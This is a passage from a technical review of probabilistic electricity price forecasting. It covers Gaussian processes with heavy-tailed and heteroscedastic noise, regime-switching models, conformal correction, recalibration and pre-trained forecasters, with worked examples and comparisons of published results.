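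Student-t noise also makes an exact calculation impossible. Either a high curve or a large error could explain the price of €360, so the distribution of the curve may have two peaks. Standard approximations fit a single normal distribution, and one of them, expectation propagation, can fail to converge. Nickisch and colleagues got nearly identical marginal likelihoods from three other approximations on 1,000 simulated observations, a tenth of which were outliers, so the choice among those three may matter little.

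They also applied t noise to 34,154 hourly readings of one household's electricity use, covering about four years. Their state-space method processed the series on a laptop in minutes. The model filled in missing days with a log score of 1.47, but they gave no result for normal noise, so the study doesn't show how much t noise helps.

In Weron and Misiorek's tests on Californian data, heavy-tailed noise made the 50% and 90% intervals too narrow. A GP with t noise could have the same problem, because it also uses one noise distribution for calm and volatile weeks.

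### Noise that changes with the inputs

A heteroscedastic GP drops the assumption of constant noise variance. It uses a second GP, g, for the logarithm of the variance:

price = f(x) + noise, where the noise has variance e^g(x)

Writing the noise variance as e^g(x) keeps it positive. The inputs x can include the hour, the forecast residual load and the share of wind power, so the interval can be narrow on a mild night and wide on an evening when supply is tight. If g has mean μ and variance τ² at the new inputs, the variance of the forecast is the variance of the curve plus e^(μ + τ²/2). The forecast distribution averages over possible noise levels, so it has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With τ = 1, the noise has an excess kurtosis of about 5.

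The likelihood has no exact formula. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias (2011), in *Variational Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, maximise a lower bound on it, using a normal approximation for g. They describe this approximation with n numbers instead of n + n(n + 1)/2, which is 336 instead of 56,952 for a window of 336 prices. Fitting takes about twice as long as for an ordinary GP. On 100 observations, their method took 4 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for a simulation method that approaches the exact answer, and the two gave almost the same distribution.

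*Bayesian inference for ordinary differential equations models with heteroscedastic measurement error* (2026) uses a simpler method. It fits an ordinary GP, treats the squared errors as observations of the noise variance, fits a second GP to them and then refits the first GP. Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias warn that a similar procedure can oscillate instead of converging. Long series are also difficult. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) finds that existing methods work well on small samples but scale poorly to large data sets with complicated noise.

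In the tests by Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias, the second function mostly improved the predicted distribution rather than the point forecast. On readings from a simulated motorcycle crash, where the noise varies greatly over time, the log score fell from 4.59 to 4.32 and the relative squared error stayed at 0.26. On a telecommunications data set, the log score fell from 2.91 to 1.80, but the relative squared error rose from 0.024 to 0.093. Most of the errors were tiny and a few were huge. The median squared error fell by almost 90%, so the model became much better on typical cases and worse on extreme ones. The same could happen with electricity prices if the model fits spikes as noise and its mean stops following them.

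They also forecast the volatility of the exchange rate between the German mark and the British pound from 1984 to 1992. They compared their model with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. Both models used the previous 120 days. The table gives the mean squared error against the squared returns, in units of 10⁻⁹.

| Days ahead | GARCH(1,1) | Heteroscedastic GP |
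|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.092 | 3.087 |
| 7 | 3.312 | 3.092 |
| 30 | 5.043 | 3.118 |

The models had equal errors one day ahead, but at 30 days the GP's error was 38% lower. A squared return is a very noisy measure of volatility, so even a perfect forecast would have a large error, which may hide some of the difference at one day. For day-ahead electricity prices, though, the one-day horizon is the relevant one.

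*Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with variational heteroscedastic Gaussian process and active learning* (2015) applied this model to electricity prices from Australia, New England and PJM, a large market in the eastern United States. To keep the computation manageable, it trains the model only on the past observations that an algorithm selects as most informative. The method is less common for prices than for other power system quantities. The forecasting part of the review by Tan and colleagues covers demand and renewable output, including a heteroscedastic GP for wind speed, but not prices.

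Regression studies of prices give mixed evidence on whether a normal distribution with a changing variance is enough. It gave Kloster and Benth's 95% bands the right coverage in Germany, but in Ciarreta and colleagues' study of Spain it did worse at the outer quantiles than a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution.

A variation on the earlier spike example shows why both can be true. Prices again average €60 in 98% of hours and €250 in 2%, but now all the spikes fall in the 10% of hours with the highest forecast residual load. In the other 90%, a heteroscedastic GP can narrow its 95% interval from €2–€126 to the correct €31–€89. In the high-load hours, one in five is a spike, and a normal distribution fitted to them gives an interval from −€62 to €258, while the correct one runs from €32 to €319. The model widens its interval at the right times, but extends it too far down and not far enough up.

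If residual load does not help predict when spikes occur, the second function learns nothing from it, and the intervals stay as wide as before on every day.

### From symptom to modification

After ruling out a missing input, the forecaster can usually tell which assumption has failed by sorting the standardised errors on new days by hour, forecast load and predicted price.

| Symptom | Change to try | What it leaves unsolved |
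|---|---|---|
| Errors grow as the predicted price moves away from its usual level | Asinh transformation, or a logarithm if prices are always positive | First spikes are still too unlikely |
| Errors are skewed in the same direction at all hours | Learned warping | The shape is the same for all hours |
| Errors are close to normal within each hour or load level, but their spread differs | Heteroscedastic GP with that hour or load as an input to the noise | Skewness within a group |
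| Isolated spikes inflate the noise or shorten the length-scale, and prices return to normal the next day | Student-t noise | Spikes that persist |
| Intervals are too narrow or too wide for a whole window, and the window is short | Student-t process | One scale for all hours |
| Outer quantiles are wrong in hours that no input distinguishes | None of these, so correct the intervals after fitting or use another forecaster | |

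Some changes combine well. For example, applying an asinh transformation to prices before fitting a heteroscedastic GP makes the upper side of the prediction interval longer than the lower side when supply is tight, which the noise function alone can't do. The transformation also leaves less variation for the noise function to model.

However, each addition has to be learned from very few spikes. If 2% of hours are spikes, a 14-day window contains about seven, often from one or two evenings.

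## Forecasting across changes of regime

A regime is a period in which the level, variability and dependence pattern of prices stay the same. When the regime changes, a Gaussian process fitted to the old prices can produce prediction intervals with the wrong centre and width for months. The forecaster's options then depend on whether past prices include the new regime.

### Lasting breaks and recurring states

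The European energy crisis of 2021 and 2022 raised the level and variability of electricity prices, and both have remained higher since. *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) dates the start of the crisis to 1 October 2021, almost five months before the invasion of Ukraine, and puts the average German price at about €30/MWh before that date and €200/MWh during the crisis. According to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons* (2024), prices have averaged slightly less than €100/MWh since 2023, compared with about €40/MWh before the crisis, and they also vary more. In the Irish market, the standard deviation of prices rose from €23/MWh in 2020 to €80/MWh in 2021 and €105/MWh in the first nine months of 2022, according to *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024).

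A change in the rules can also cause a lasting break. Until July 2021, Spanish bids had to lie between zero and €180.30/MWh. Ciarreta and colleagues describe the reform that moved the limits to −€500 and €3,000, and a further rise in the upper limit to €4,000 in May 2022. The average Spanish price in 2022, €168, was close to the old maximum.

Other regimes recur, such as scarcity, when nearly all power stations are running, and surplus, when wind and solar power cover most of the demand. A market can pass through both in one week, and several years of data contain many examples of each. The forecaster mainly has to predict which regime is coming, and forecasts of residual load help. After a lasting break, there are no past examples of the new behaviour, so the forecaster has to learn it quickly or find an input that explains it.

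Fuel and carbon prices were useful inputs for modelling electricity prices in the 2022 crisis. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) uses a dispatch model, which calculates the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand and the resulting price. With fixed fuel and carbon prices, its hourly European prices for 2020 to 2024 had an average percentage error of 53.5%, and 96.7% in 2022. With the actual fuel and carbon prices, the five-year average fell to 21.3%. Much of the apparent change of regime was therefore the effect of more expensive gas on the existing supply curve. For example, if a gas power station uses 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, a rise in the gas price from €20 to €100 per MWh raises its fuel cost from €40 to €200 per MWh of electricity. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* also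 found that fuel and electricity prices rose sharply together in every area it studied.

A GP with the gas price as an input could have followed part of this rise, but only with a suitable kernel. Gas prices in 2022 were far above those in earlier data. With an RBF kernel on the gas price, a day with such prices has almost no covariance with any earlier day, so the forecast returns to the prior mean from before the crisis. A linear kernel instead extrapolates the relation between gas and electricity prices.

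### What a stationary kernel does with two regimes

A stationary kernel gives the curve the same variance at all times. If the data come from a calm regime and a turbulent one, the marginal likelihood is highest for a variance between those of the two regimes.

The standard deviation of raw Spanish electricity prices was €11.4 in 2020 and €69.4 in 2022. A model with good inputs would have smaller errors in both years. Suppose that a forecaster knows each year's average price, that prices are normally distributed around it, and that the model uses a single variance for both years. That variance is the average of the two years' variances, (11.4² + 69.4²)/2 ≈ 2,473, so the standard deviation is €49.7.

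| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% band with the year's own standard deviation | ±€22 | ±€136 |
| 95% band with the pooled standard deviation | ±€97 | ±€97 |
| Coverage of the pooled band | 100% | 84% |
| Expected CRPS, own standard deviation | €6.4 | €39.2 |
| Expected CRPS, pooled standard deviation | €12.7 | €40.1 |

The pooled band is 4.4 times too wide in 2020, the calm year, and 30% too narrow in 2022, the turbulent one. Its overall coverage of 92% makes the error look small. The CRPS almost doubles in 2020 but rises by only 2% in 2022, because a band four times too wide scores much worse than one 30% too narrow.

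A worse model can have even better overall coverage. If the forecaster also uses one average price for both years, about €101, the standard deviation rises to €83 and the 95% band runs from −€62 to €265. This band contains practically every price from 2020 and 92% of those from 2022, or 96% overall. But a band from €12 to €56 would have contained about 95% of the 2020 prices. A model fitted only to 2020 has a band that is too narrow for 2022. Even with the right average price for 2022, its 95% band would contain only 25% of that year's prices.

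Pooling also affects the length-scale. If prices drift slowly in one regime and change within a day in the other, the fitted length-scale is a compromise, so the forecast gives today's price the wrong weight in both regimes.

### Short windows and change points

The simplest response is to fit the model only to a window of recent prices. After a break, old prices leave the window one day at a time, and the fitted variance moves towards that of the new regime. The table gives the coverage of a nominal 95% band, again using the Spanish standard deviations and assuming that the market changes overnight from the calm regime to the turbulent one.

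| Days since the break | 28-day window | One-year window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69% | 32% | 29% |
| 28 | 95% | 47% | 38% |
| 90 | 95% | 69% | 55% |
| 182 | 95% | 84% | 69% |

With a two-year window, the intervals would still be much too narrow six months after a change of regime. Short windows work well for lasting breaks, but they discard data from recurring states, so the model has to treat the first windless winter evening as a new regime.

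A change-point kernel keeps the old data but reduces their influence. It combines a kernel k₁ for the time before the change with a kernel k₂ for the time after it:

k(t, t′) = (1 − s(t))(1 − s(t′)) k₁(t, t′) + s(t) s(t′) k₂(t, t′)

The function s rises from 0 to 1 around the change. If it jumps straight from 0 to 1, prices before and after the change have zero covariance. Each side then has its own variance and length-scale, which removes the pooling problem. AutoGP, the kernel search program of Saad and colleagues, includes kernels of this kind.

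If a Gaussian process treats prices before and after a change of regime as independent, the old prices contribute nothing to the forecast. On the day after the change, the model has only one day of data from which to estimate the new variance, so the priors on the hyperparameters largely determine the width of the interval. This discards useful information about electricity prices, because a crisis changes the price level far more than it changes which hours are most expensive. Demand still rises in the evening, for example, when people cook dinner. The forecaster can keep the daily pattern by adding a periodic kernel that covers both periods and letting only the other parts of the kernel change.

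The forecaster also has to work out when the regime changed. Piantino and Lopes (2026), in *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model*, trace one approach to two 2010 papers, by Saatçi and colleagues and by Garnett and colleagues. Both fit a GP to each segment of the series and process the data in order. After each observation, they update the probability that a new segment has begun, using an assumed frequency of changes.

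### Markov-switching models

Markov-switching models were designed for regimes that return. The economist James Hamilton introduced them in 1989 in a study of business cycles. The model assumes that the market is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own price process. The state on any day depends only on the state the day before, through a table of probabilities:

| | Ordinary tomorrow | Spike tomorrow |
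|---|---|---|
| Ordinary today | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Spike today | 0.544 | 0.456 |

Weron estimated from German daily average prices for 2001 to 2006 that the chance of a spike the next day is 3% after an ordinary day and 46% after a spike. A GP with fixed hyperparameters has no equivalent mechanism, because its forecast interval is equally wide in both cases.

The states are hidden, so the fitting procedure has to infer them. Hamilton's standard method from 1990 starts with guessed parameters and calculates the probability that each day belonged to each state. It then re-estimates the parameters, using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. Like the optimisers used to fit GPs, it can stop at a local maximum.

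Forecasters use the same kind of calculation to update the probability of each state daily. Suppose that price errors have a standard deviation of €11.4 in a calm state and €69.4 in a turbulent one, and that this morning the probability of turbulence was 1%. If the price then misses the forecast by €40, the probability of turbulence rises to 40%, because an error of that size is about 66 times as likely in the turbulent state. Suppose turbulence lasts another day with probability 0.95 and follows a calm day with probability 0.01. A second error of €40 tomorrow would then raise the probability of turbulence to 98%, while an error of €5 would reduce it to 10%. The model thus responds to a change in one or two days, while a long window needs weeks or months.

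Weron credits Ethier and Mount with first applying regime-switching models to electricity prices, in 1998. In 2003, Huisman and Mahieu proposed a model with a third state that pulled the price back down right after a spike, which ruled out two high prices in a row. Huisman and de Jong removed this restriction the same year by giving the ordinary and spike states independent price processes. When a spike ends, the ordinary process continues as if the spike had not happened.

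Weron's main contribution was to check which days the models classified as spikes. When the models were fitted to the logarithms of prices, they put many low prices in the spike state. In Spain, the average log price was 3.34 in the spike state and 3.62 in the ordinary state. When the model was fitted to the prices themselves, with a heavy-tailed distribution for spikes, it identified practically all the real spikes in four markets and misclassified far fewer low prices. Weron regarded sudden drops as unimportant because they were small in euros. That was reasonable in 2008, but a 2026 model for a market with prices down to −€500 would need a separate state for surplus.

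### A forecast with two peaks

If the market may be in either of two states tomorrow, a single bell curve describes neither of them. Consider the evening after a €360 spike. Suppose that there is a 46% chance that the shortage continues, with a price of around €360 and a standard deviation of €50. Otherwise the price returns to around €80, with a standard deviation of €13.5. The forecast is a weighted sum of two normal distributions. Its mean is

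0.46 × 360 + 0.54 × 80 ≈ €209

Its variance again has a part within the states and a part between them:

0.46 × 50² + 0.54 × 13.5² + 0.46 × 0.54 × 280² ≈ 20,700

The standard deviation of the price is €144, and 94% of the variance comes from not knowing the state. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 32% chance of a price between €120 and €240, but the actual chance is about 0.5%. The normal distribution's 95% interval runs from −€73 to €491, although a negative price is practically impossible in either state.

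A single interval summarizes even the correct distribution poorly. The central 95% interval runs from €57 to €440, but the price will almost certainly not fall in much of that range. Two separate ranges, €54 to €106 and €262 to €458, together also contain 95% of the probability and are a third narrower in total. This matters to a retailer who could buy the power in advance at €250. The offer looks expensive compared with the expected price of €209, but a retailer who declines it has a 45% chance of paying more in the auction, usually over €100 more.

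When the price distribution has one peak for a shortage and another for no shortage, the median is an unstable point forecast. It is €100 if the chance of a shortage is 46% and €288 if it is 54%. The mean changes gradually, but it lies between the peaks, at a price that almost never occurs.

This may partly explain why Markov-switching models have described prices better than they have forecast them. Nan, Bordignon and colleagues (2010), in *The Forecasting Accuracy of Electricity Price Formation Models*, compared four kinds of model on British prices for five half-hours of the working day. They fitted the models to data from April 2005 onwards and tested them from January to September 2006. The simplest was an autoregression with one other input, the spare generating capacity expected for that half-hour. In the fitting period, the two-state model's squared error for 6.30 to 7 pm was 449,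 against 820 for the simple model. In the test period, no model was significantly better than the simple one for any half-hour or season.

The switching model did best for the same half-hour in winter, when spikes are largest, but even there its squared error was only 5% lower and the difference was not significant. Nan and colleagues made each forecast by averaging the two states' predictions, weighted by the probability of each state. This average is the best forecast under squared error, but it discards the two peaks of the forecast distribution. They did not score any distributions, so their study doesn't show whether the model would have given better intervals.

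### A separate Gaussian process for each regime

A forecaster can give each regime its own GP. Tresp (2000) and Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001) developed such mixtures. In Tresp's version, a gating function uses the inputs to calculate the probability that each GP applies. The same GP could be used each time a regime returns. For electricity, the gate could use the forecast of residual load, with one GP for surplus, one for ordinary hours and one for scarcity. If one in five high-load hours is a spike, the mixture's forecast distribution for those hours has a small second peak, whereas a heteroscedastic GP can only widen its single bell curve.

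Piantino and Lopes designed their model for lasting breaks. Each regime is an unbroken stretch of time with its own length-scale and variance, and the model infers the number of regimes and their dates from the data. The prior is a Pitman–Yor process, a distribution over ways of dividing the series that allows a few long regimes alongside many short ones. A simulation draws many possible divisions, favouring those that fit the data better. Each draw gives a forecast from the GP of its last regime. The final forecast averages 500 draws, so its intervals are wider when the current regime is uncertain.

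They tested the model on daily values of the logarithm of the VIX, which measures the stock market volatility that investors expect, and of the yield on 10-year US government bonds. They fitted every model to data from 2015 to 2023 and forecast one to five trading days ahead throughout 2024, adding new observations each day without refitting. They compared four versions of their model with single stationary GPs. The table shows the CRPS divided by the standard deviation of the 2024 values.

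| Model | VIX, 1 day | VIX, 5 days | Yield, 1 day | Yield, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes, RBF, fixed noise | 0.369 | 0.761 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Regimes, RBF, fitted noise | 0.322 | 0.752 | 0.158 | 0.403 |
| Regimes, Matérn-3/2, fitted noise | 0.272 | 0.674 | 0.149 | 0.483 |
| Regimes, Matérn-3/2, fitted noise, mean for each regime | 0.227 | 0.482 | 0.141 | 0.377 |
| Single GP, RBF | 0.249 | 0.533 | 0.161 | 0.517 |
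| Single GP, Matérn-3/2 | 0.230 | 0.496 | 0.137 | 0.347 |

On the VIX, the best regime model beat the best single GP at every horizon, but only by 1% at one day and 3% at five. On the yield, the single Matérn GP had a better CRPS than the regime model at every horizon. The regime model's point forecasts of the yield were slightly better from three days ahead, but its intervals were too wide. Its 95% intervals five days ahead contained all 250 values in 2024, when about 12 should have fallen outside. Piantino and Lopes report no significance tests, and a difference of 3% over one year could easily be due to chance.

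The choice of kernel mattered more than the regimes. Replacing the RBF kernel with Matérn-3/2 in a single GP reduced the five-day CRPS by 7% on the VIX and by 33% on the yield. Comparing the best regime model only with the RBF GP would have suggested that regimes reduce the CRPS by 10% on the VIX and 27% on the yield.

Giving each regime its own mean also mattered a great deal. Without one, the curve in every regime has a prior mean of zero on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a VIX of 1. The index was around 10 to 12 even in its calmest years. This is probably why the versions without a regime mean did so badly five days ahead, when forecasts have had time to revert toward the prior mean. Electricity forecasters face the same problem after a regime break if they update the variance but keep the old mean.

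The best regime model fitted the 2015–2023 VIX data with a CRPS 29% lower than the single Matérn GP's, but little of this advantage carried over to the following year. The version with the best forecasts used about 51 regimes, which are harder to interpret than the roughly 13 found when the noise was fixed at a deliberately high level. The 13-regime version started new regimes at the Chinese stock market crash of August 2015, the volatility spike of February 2018 and the start of the pandemic. It treated shorter spikes, such as those after the Brexit vote and the invasion of Ukraine, as part of longer regimes.

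The model cannot predict a new regime, because each draw extends its last regime into the future. With 51 regimes in 2,264 trading days, a new one began on about 2% of days, so the chance of a change within the next five days was about one in ten. The forecast leaves this chance out. A Markov-switching model includes it, but only for changes to states that have already occurred.

Applying the model to electricity would take further work. Its only input is time, and Piantino and Lopes describe it as less suited to states that recur or switch rapidly. It may work best for the slow part of the price, such as a weekly average. They also suggest adding a component that all regimes share, which would keep the old data's information about long-term movements.

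### Regimes in German electricity prices

Das and Schlüter (2025), in *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support*, used regimes to forecast German day-ahead prices from 2021 to 2023. For each test day, they fitted a version of the Markov-switching model to the daily average prices of the previous four years. This version infers the number of states from the data, and they usually found four to six. They then trained a separate conditional neural process for each state. A conditional neural process is a neural network that, like a GP, takes past examples and returns a normal distribution for each new input.

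The state of the next day is unknown, so another neural network estimates the probability of each state from that day's inputs, such as the forecast residual load. The forecast is the sum of the normal distributions weighted by these probabilities, as in the two-peak example. Most of the weights were close to 0 or 1, so the forecast usually had a single peak. The network identified the correct state on about 90% of held-out days in a typical data set, so weights this extreme were probably overconfident.

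Das and Schlüter compared their model with LEAR and a neural network. The table gives the mean absolute errors in €/MWh. It also includes the GP without regimes from the earlier German study by Das and colleagues, because the errors of both benchmarks match those in that study.

| Model | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural process per regime | 14.9 | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Neural network | 14.3 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
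| LEAR | 15.3 | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| GP without regimes | 13.2 | 28.5 | 15.4 |

The regime model beat LEAR in every year, but it beat the neural network only in 2023, by an insignificant 1%. The ordinary GP beat the regime model in all three years, and by the most in 2022, when its error was 20% lower. A likely reason is that the regime model treated a lasting break as a recurring state. It can only choose among states from the past four years, and few of those days resembled the crisis. Splitting the data by state also leaves few days to train on. In one example, the rarest state had 5 of the 291 held-out days, which suggests that a network with 248 inputs would have only about 25 days from four years of data.

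The study doesn't show whether using regimes improved the intervals. Das and Schlüter report the coverage and average width of their intervals for each year, but not the intended coverage. All six figures match those that Das and colleagues gave for the GP, to the nearest percentage point and euro. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same six numbers, so one set is probably a copying error.

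The significance tests are also inconsistent with the reported errors. Das and Schlüter write that their model significantly outperformed the neural network in 2021, but in their table the model has higher errors than the network on all four measures that year.

They ranked the models with a method that combines forecast errors and simulated battery profits into one score. In their abstract, they name both LEAR and the regime model as the winner for 2021, but LEAR scored higher that year, with 0.58 against 0.53. The regime model scored highest in 2022 and 2023. Some of the battery figures appear to have misplaced decimal points, so the ranking is uncertain.

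The simulated profits are more informative than the combined score. When the battery bought at low forecast prices and sold at high ones, LEAR earned the most in every year, despite having the largest errors. In 2022 its trades earned 88% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of prices, compared with 85% for the regime model. A battery schedule depends on the order of prices within the day, and an error that shifts every hour's price by €40 doesn't change that order. Detecting a new price level is therefore worth much more to a retailer with fixed-price customers than to a battery owner who trades within the day.

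## Correcting the intervals or using another forecaster

If changing the kernel or the noise model does not fix a Gaussian process's intervals, the forecaster can adjust them using the model's past errors, combine the GP with other models, or replace it. Which of these helps depends largely on whether the intervals are wrong by a similar amount in all hours or only in some.

### Conformal prediction

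Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors that the model has already made on new prices. For the 90% intervals of a GP, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Collect the day-ahead forecasts of the last 60 days and their 1,440 hourly errors.
2. Divide the size of each error by the standard deviation that the GP gave for that price.
3. Sort the results and pick the one at position 0.9 × 1,441, rounded up, which is the 1,297th smallest.
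4. Multiply the next day's standard deviations by this number instead of 1.645.

In the earlier example, the errors followed a t distribution, and the 50% intervals were right but the 90% intervals contained only 85% of prices. If the errors follow that distribution, the number in step 3 is about 1.94, and the 90% interval for the forecast of €81.6 with a standard deviation of €13.5 widens from €59–€104 to €55–€108. If the GP had been under-confident and the number were 1.5, the interval would narrow to €61–€102.

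The result has a coverage guarantee that does not depend on the kernel or on normal errors. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,441 old and new errors, the chance that it is no larger than the chosen one is 1,297/1,441, or just over 90%. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, extended the GP in this way, and its intervals keep the required coverage even if the model is completely wrong. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) also divides the errors by the GP's standard deviation, and finds that the corrected intervals tend to be wider where the model's errors are larger. That paper uses GPs as fast substitutes for slow computer simulations, whose runs have no order in time.

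Electricity prices are ordered in time, which weakens the guarantee. Errors from a calm spring are not interchangeable with those from a heatwave in June, so forecasters usually recalculate the correction every day from a recent window. This restores coverage gradually after a change of regime and often works well on average. Kath and Ziel, whose results Agrawal and O'Sullivan review, used scaled errors on Nordic prices from 2013. Their 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.3% of prices, compared with 80.9% for QRA, but were also wider.

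Even a perfect coverage guarantee would hold only on average across hours. The correction for a 90% interval does not depend on how large the biggest 10% of errors are, so if spikes occur in 2% of hours, doubling the size of every spike would leave it unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps only if it is larger when errors are likely to be larger. For a GP with fixed hyperparameters and time as its only input, the standard deviation is the same after a price of €360 as after one of €90. The corrected interval after the spike would run from €242 to €294 and would still miss a return to normal prices.

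Correcting the outer quantiles requires many more errors. With 1,440 errors and a separate correction for each end, the upper end of a 99% interval depends on the seventh-largest error, and the seven largest could all come from one evening.

Conformal prediction also gives separate intervals rather than a joint distribution. A battery owner could keep the GP's correlations by multiplying the whole covariance matrix by one factor, which is (1.94/1.645)² ≈ 1.39 in the example. This corrects the 90% intervals but leaves the 99% intervals too narrow, because the distribution is still normal.

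### A year of British prices

Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared conformal correction with model combination on hourly British day-ahead prices. They used 2023 and 2024 for development and tested on all of 2025. They refitted the models every week, using only information published before the auction's order deadline at 9.20 am on the day before delivery.

The LEAR benchmark makes three point forecasts from training windows of different lengths, and QRA turns these into quantiles. The second model, a quantile regression forest, grows 500 decision trees that each sort past hours into small groups with similar inputs. For a new hour, it finds the matching groups and takes the quantiles from the actual prices in them, so a past spike remains part of the forecast whenever similar conditions return. The third model is a recurrent neural network that takes the previous day's 24 prices, then the forecasts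 of demand, wind and solar power for each hour of the next day, along with gas and carbon prices.

They also used QRA to combine whole models, with each model's quantiles as inputs instead of point forecasts. The table gives the results, with scores and widths in £/MWh. The last column covers the 52 hours with prices above £200.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Winkler score | Coverage above £200 |
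|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR with QRA | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Neural network, conformal correction | not reported | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
| Network and forest combined | 5.23 | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |
| All three combined | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

The network and LEAR had almost perfect average coverage but missed nearly all the spikes. Even a perfect forecaster would cover fewer than 90% of hours chosen by their actual price, so 71% may be close to the best possible. But the forest also had better proper scores at the upper end, with a pinball loss of 1.22 for the 95% quantile, against 1.39 for the network and 1.70 for LEAR. The network was better in the middle of the distribution, and the 4% difference in CRPS between the network and the forest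 was not significant.

LEAR had less information than the others because its standard inputs leave out gas prices and the spare capacity on the system. Its 6% is therefore a result of these missing inputs as well as its linear form.

The conformal correction added one number to the upper end of every interval and another to the lower end, both recalculated daily from the last 60 days. It balanced the misses above and below the interval, as intended, but widened the intervals by only £1.60 on average and covered 10 of the 52 spikes, up from 6. The Winkler score became slightly worse because the penalty for the extra width outweighed the gain from better coverage. This was a hard test for the method, since the network's 90% intervals needed almost no correction. Its 80% intervals contained only 77.8% of prices, and the correction raised this to 80.1%, again without improving the Winkler score.

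Combining the network and the forest raised the coverage of spikes to 65% while adding only £0.30 to the average width, because QRA shifted width to the hours where the intervals had been too narrow. It learned to give the forest the larger weight in both tails and the network the larger weight in the middle. The two models also relied on the inputs differently. Removing gas prices raised the network's loss by 20% and the forest's by only 2%, while removing wind forecasts raised the network's loss by 19% and the forest's by 38%. The combination covered 81% of negative prices, slightly less than the 87% covered by the network alone.

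The 52 expensive hours came from far fewer separate events, with many of them in January 2025, so the exact percentages could be quite different in another year. The forest also cannot forecast a price higher than any in its last 364 days. The highest price of 2025 was £620, above every earlier price in the data, so none of the forest's quantiles could have reached it.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not test a GP, but part of their explanation applies to one. A single correction for all hours contains no information about when a spike is likely, whatever the model. Scaling the correction by the GP's standard deviation would widen the intervals more in hours when that standard deviation is larger. In a standard GP, these are not necessarily the hours when supply is tight, but they might be in a heteroscedastic GP that uses forecast residual load. Combining such a GP with conformal correction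 is worth testing.

It is less clear whether a GP would miss as many spikes as the network did. A GP with residual load as an input can raise its mean on evenings when supply is tight, but the result would depend on its kernel. QRA requires only a model's quantiles, so a GP could replace the network and be combined with the forest. That should help if the GP and the forest make different errors, which is plausible because the GP interpolates smoothly and the forest reuses past prices. The combined forecast would have separate quantiles for each hour but would lose the GP's joint distribution across hours.

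### Recalibrating one range of prices

Another kind of correction changes the shape of the whole distribution. The forecaster compares the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies and relabels them to match. For example, if prices fell below the model's 10% quantile 16% of the time, the forecaster treats that value as the 16% quantile. This corrects the probabilities on average over all hours, so errors can remain in a rare range of prices.

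Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, apply the same relabelling separately to each range of prices. For German prices, they used one range for negative prices and four for the rest. They take the part of the forecast distribution that falls in each range, rescale it to a total probability of one and relabel it using past prices in that range. They then adjust the weights of the ranges so that the average forecast probability of each range matches how often prices fell in it.

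They tested this on a neural network that forecasts the four parameters of a JSU distribution for each hour. The test covered 2019 and 2020, and the recalibration used the network's forecasts from the previous 182 days. The calibration errors in the table measure the squared gaps between stated and observed probabilities, so lower is better.

| Forecast | CRPS | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
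|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, uncorrected | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Relabelled over all prices | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Relabelled depending on the forecast | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Relabelled within each range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The uncorrected network predicted about the right number of negative prices but exaggerated how far below zero they would fall. Relabelling over all prices did not help. Relabelling within each range removed over 90% of the error for negative prices but raised the CRPS by 2%.

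For each hour with a negative price, this check measures only where the price fell within the negative part of the forecast. It therefore avoids the bias that affects coverage by price level, and a perfect forecaster would pass it.

The method works with any continuous distribution, so it could stretch the upper tail of a GP's normal distribution and compress the lower one. But the chance of a negative price on a particular day still comes from the original forecast, scaled by constants, so the method can't identify negative hours that the forecast missed. It also needs enough examples. In 2020, German prices were negative in about 3.4% of hours, or roughly 150 hours in a 182-day window. British prices above £200 are rarer, and their rate would give about 26 hours in the same window, often from the same few evenings.

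### Pre-trained models

A pre-trained model, often called a foundation model, learns from a very large collection of data sets. It can then forecast a new series without further training, using past prices and other inputs that the forecaster supplies as context. Forecasters call this zero-shot use. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the series of interest.

Early results on electricity prices were mixed. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* cites a comparison by Hornek and colleagues in five European markets in 2024, in which none of six pre-trained models was significantly better than a simple method that splits the series into seasonal patterns.

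Lettner and colleagues tested two such models, Moirai and ChronosX, on German prices in 2024. The best zero-shot version had a CRPS of 15.76, and fine-tuning on German prices lowered this to 13.63. A much smaller neural network with QRA, trained on the same prices, scored between 16.57 and 17.07 after tuning. Adding 14 neighbouring price zones to its training data lowered its CRPS to about 13.6, which matched ChronosX with 400 times fewer parameters. Training took 1.2 kWh for the small network and 6.9 kWh for ChronosX.

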